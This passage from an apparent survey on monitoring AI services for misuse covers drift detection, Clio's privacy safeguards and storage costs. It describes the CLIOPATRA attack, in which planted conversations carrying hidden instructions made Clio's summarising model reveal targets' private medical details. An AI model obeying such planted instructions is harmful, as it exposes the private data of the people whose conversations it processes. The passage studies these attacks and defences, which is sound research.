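A large service has enough data to detect a change in 1% of its traffic, but the test can't show whether misuse caused it. A sale, a delivery strike or a new product can also change what a shop's customers ask about. By the formula above, a million queries are enough to detect a shift of about 0.3% of a standard deviation, and Monday's traffic may well differ from Sunday's by more than that. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference even between MNIST's own training and test sets, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

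To address this problem, they have people label the most unusual inputs and check whether the model gets them wrong. If it doesn't, they consider the drift harmless. This would catch a picture of a digit that the classifier calls a fish, but a chatbot misused to write Python may write it correctly, and the check would then miss the misuse. PRADA suggests setting the threshold during a training period that contains only legitimate queries. The operator then has to be sure that no attacker was active in that period and that later customers will behave similarly.

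### Privacy and storage

Monitoring a stream means keeping records of what customers do, which can raise privacy concerns. Clio's designers say that analysts see only descriptions of groups. The models that write summaries are instructed to leave out private information, the system drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes descriptions that still reveal private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no groups with private data.

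These protections also hinder detection, because dropping small groups hides a lone abuser. For safety work, Anthropic therefore switches off the minimum group sizes and the final check, and links the results to accounts. It restricts access to a few staff and doesn't act automatically on the groups alone. Customers then have to trust the company's internal controls.

Even the protected version may leak private data. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by planting conversations that resembled a target's and contained hidden instructions. Clio grouped the planted conversations with the target's, and the instructions made the group's description reveal private details. The targets were synthetic medical conversations mixed with real ones. An attacker who knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom recovered the disease in up to 65%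 of cases.

Anthropic replies in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) that such planting is possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. The company samples conversations at random, publishes the sampling period only after a study, and has staff review every description. In a two-week audit, a team at Imperial College London tried to identify users from the published data and failed. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider an attacker who plants conversations, and that outside researchers may know a study's design beforehand. They want formal privacy guarantees, which Tamkin and colleagues consider difficult to apply to free text.

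Random sampling substantially protects any one person. If one conversation in a hundred is sampled, even a perfect attack on a chosen conversation fails 99% of the time. But the experiment shows that several informal safeguards can fail together once the target and the planted conversations are in the data.

Storage is a smaller problem. PRADA keeps 1 to 30 MB of pictures for a client who has sent 6,000 queries, and describes this as reasonable for a few hundred clients at once. A million such clients would need 1 to 30 terabytes. An operator who only wants to watch topics could keep 20 counters per account, which takes about 80 MB for a million accounts and stores no customer's words. But nobody could then reread the messages to check whether a flag was right.
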